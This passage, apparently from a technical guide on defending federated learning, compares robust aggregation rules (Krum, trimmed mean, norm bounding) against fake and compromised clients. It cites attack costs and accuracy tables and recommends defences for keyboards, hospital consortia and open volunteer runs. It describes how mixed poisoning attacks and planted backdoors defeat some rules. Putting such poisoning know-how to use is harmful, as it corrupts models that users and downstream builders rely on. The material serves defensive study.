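Three of the 14 surveyed platforms have robust rules. IBM's lists Krum, while Flower and Alibaba's FederatedScope both list Krum and Bulyan. Seven platforms list secure aggregation, including IBM's and Flower. An operator who wants both should check that the platform can apply Krum under secure aggregation, because the ordinary protocol doesn't allow it. The survey doesn't cover NVIDIA FLARE. For any platform, the operator should check the documentation of the installed version and confirm that the robust rule is switched on.

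### The case for assuming a stronger attacker

A long-standing principle in cryptography is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the secret keys. By this standard, an operator shouldn't choose a defence just because it stops the attackers seen so far. Attackers can read the same papers as the operator, find out which rule the server uses and adapt, as the fully informed attacker did in the tests described earlier. The share of malicious clients isn't fixed either, because an attacker who can control 2% of clients will aim for that if the defence works only up to 1%.

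An attacker may also be able to reach that share for much less than the price of breaking into phones suggests. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, distinguish compromised clients, which hold real data, from fake ones that the attacker registers. They assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in 100 has the target app and its data, so a compromised client costs $100 and a fake one $1.

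They also tested a mixed attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the synthetic images to many fake clients. The fake clients can then estimate what honest updates look like and adapt their attack to the server's rule. The table shows the best accuracy a photo classifier reached when 10% of about 1,000 clients were malicious.

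| Rule | No attack | 112 fake ($112) | 5 compromised, 106 fake ($500) | 100 compromised ($10,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Median | 76.1% | 49.0% | 33.5% | 33.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 83.7% | 43.9% | 27.9% | 27.3% |
| MultiKrum | 83.4% | 82.1% | 35.7% | 34.2% |
| Norm bounding, limit 0.5 | 78.9% | 52.5% | 44.8% | 41.7% |
| Norm bounding, limit 2.0 | 83.7% | 25.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The mixed attack did almost as much damage as 100 compromised clients and cost a twentieth as much. MultiKrum stopped fake clients that knew nothing about the data, but an attacker with data from just five real clients could defeat it. Norm bounding also weakened late in training. With a limit of 0.5, honest updates had shrunk below the limit by about round 1,500 of 2,000, while malicious updates were still at the limit. The operator should therefore lower the limit as honest updates shrink.

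The prices are assumed, and the damage depends on the task. On the handwriting task, the mixed attack at the same 10% share lowered accuracy by only about five points with the median and MultiKrum.

These results are compatible with those of *Back to the Drawing Board*, which Houmansadr also co-wrote and which assumes that the operator already keeps fake accounts out. Both papers consider mass registration of fake clients unrealistic for a system like Gboard. To make up 10% of clients, an attacker needs one fake client for every nine honest ones, or about 111 million for an app with a billion users. In an open run with 70 honest participants, eight fake clients are enough. To decide which study applies, an operator should first find out how hard it is to register another client.

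One dishonest member is a large share of a small consortium. In a federation of ten hospitals, it is 10% of the clients in every round. *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) reports a small simulation with synthetic data in which five of 20 institutions reversed and doubled their updates. With plain averaging, the attack cut accuracy from 84.1% to 67.7%. But about 70% of the examples belonged to one class, and the model had almost stopped recognising the other. Its F1 score on the smaller class, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.72 to 0.03. The trimmed mean raised the score to 0.39, but adding noise for privacy cut it to 0.12. This single test of a simple attack is weak evidence about real hospitals, but it shows that overall accuracy can hide the most important failure.

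An ordinary test set may not reveal a backdoor on rare inputs at all. A small share of malicious clients is also less reassuring against such backdoors, because they only have to be present in the released model.

This case is strongest for integrity attacks and for systems that anyone can join. For availability attacks on a well-protected system that trains on phones, the 2022 argument about costs still holds, and a simple defence with regular checkpoints is probably enough.

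### What a robust rule costs when nobody attacks

A stronger defence has a downside in every round, including those without attackers. The table gives accuracy without any attack. The first column comes from *Back to the Drawing Board* and the other two from Mozaffari and colleagues, who didn't report results for plain averaging.

| Rule | Photos, 2022 study | Photos, 2024 study | Handwriting, 2024 study |
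|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 86.6% | | |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% | 83.7% (limit 2.0) | 87.5% (limit 2.0) |
| Norm bounding, tighter | | 78.9% (limit 0.5) | 86.4% (limit 0.5) |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 83.7% | 87.5% |
| MultiKrum | 86.2% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| Geometric median | 84.6% | | |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% | 76.1% | 84.3% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% | | |
| Krum | 46.9% | | |

The trimmed mean, MultiKrum and a loose norm bound barely reduce accuracy on these tasks, but Krum reduces it too much to be used here. On photos, the coordinate-wise median was 2.4 points less accurate than the best rule in the 2022 study and 7.6 points less accurate in the 2024 study, where clients' data differed more. Other settings differed too, but in theory the loss grows as clients' data become more varied. An operator should therefore measure the loss on data divided as unevenly as the real clients'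 data.

Tightening the norm limit from 2.0 to 0.5 lowered accuracy on photos by 4.8 points without an attack and raised it by 31.7 points when 10% of clients were compromised. If every point of accuracy were worth the same, the tighter limit would be the better choice once the chance of such an attack exceeded about 13%. But a photo classifier with 41.7% accuracy may be as useless to its owner as one with 10%, in which case the tighter limit doesn't help. The operator should first decide the lowest accuracy at which the model is still worth using.

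### Three deployments

For a phone keyboard, a planted suggestion is worse than a general loss of quality. The operator can try each new model on a small group of phones and keep the old one if typing gets worse, but can't test every phrase an attacker might choose.

In a consortium of ten hospitals, $f$ should count faulty members as well as dishonest ones. Setting $f=2$ covers one dishonest hospital and one with a broken data pipeline. The smallest squared error that can be guaranteed then rises from an eighth of the honest variance, at $f=1$, to a third.

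In an open volunteer run, the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people behind them. The operator should base $f$ on how much computing power or deposited money one party could control. The operators' reports discussed earlier describe only one kind of abuse, cheating for rewards, but a backdoor could do more harm because others may download the finished model and build on it.

| | Phone keyboard | Hospital consortium | Open volunteer run |
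|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | A few compromised phones; many fake ones if registration is weak | One compromised or dishonest member, or a faulty data pipeline | Participants cheating for rewards; one party using many accounts |
| Worse failure | A planted suggestion that reaches every user | Wrong answers for one kind of patient while overall accuracy looks normal | A backdoor in a model that others download |
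| Minimum defence | Device checks at registration, a limit on examples per client, norm bounding, large random samples, staged release | Contracts, trimmed mean with mixing, worker momentum, fine-tuning on trusted data, tests at every hospital | A cost for each identity, robust aggregation or checks between stages, random recomputation, old checkpoints |
| Accuracy cost without attack | Close to zero if the norm limit is loose | Must be measured; patients with rare conditions may lose most | Must be measured, along with the extra computing time |
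| Evidence to demand | The cost of adding a fake client; attacks at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%; planted backdoors measured in the released model | Results with one and two malicious members; accuracy by hospital and patient group; backdoor attacks adapted to the defence | The largest share one party could buy; how much work auditors repeat; backdoor tests after the final safety training |
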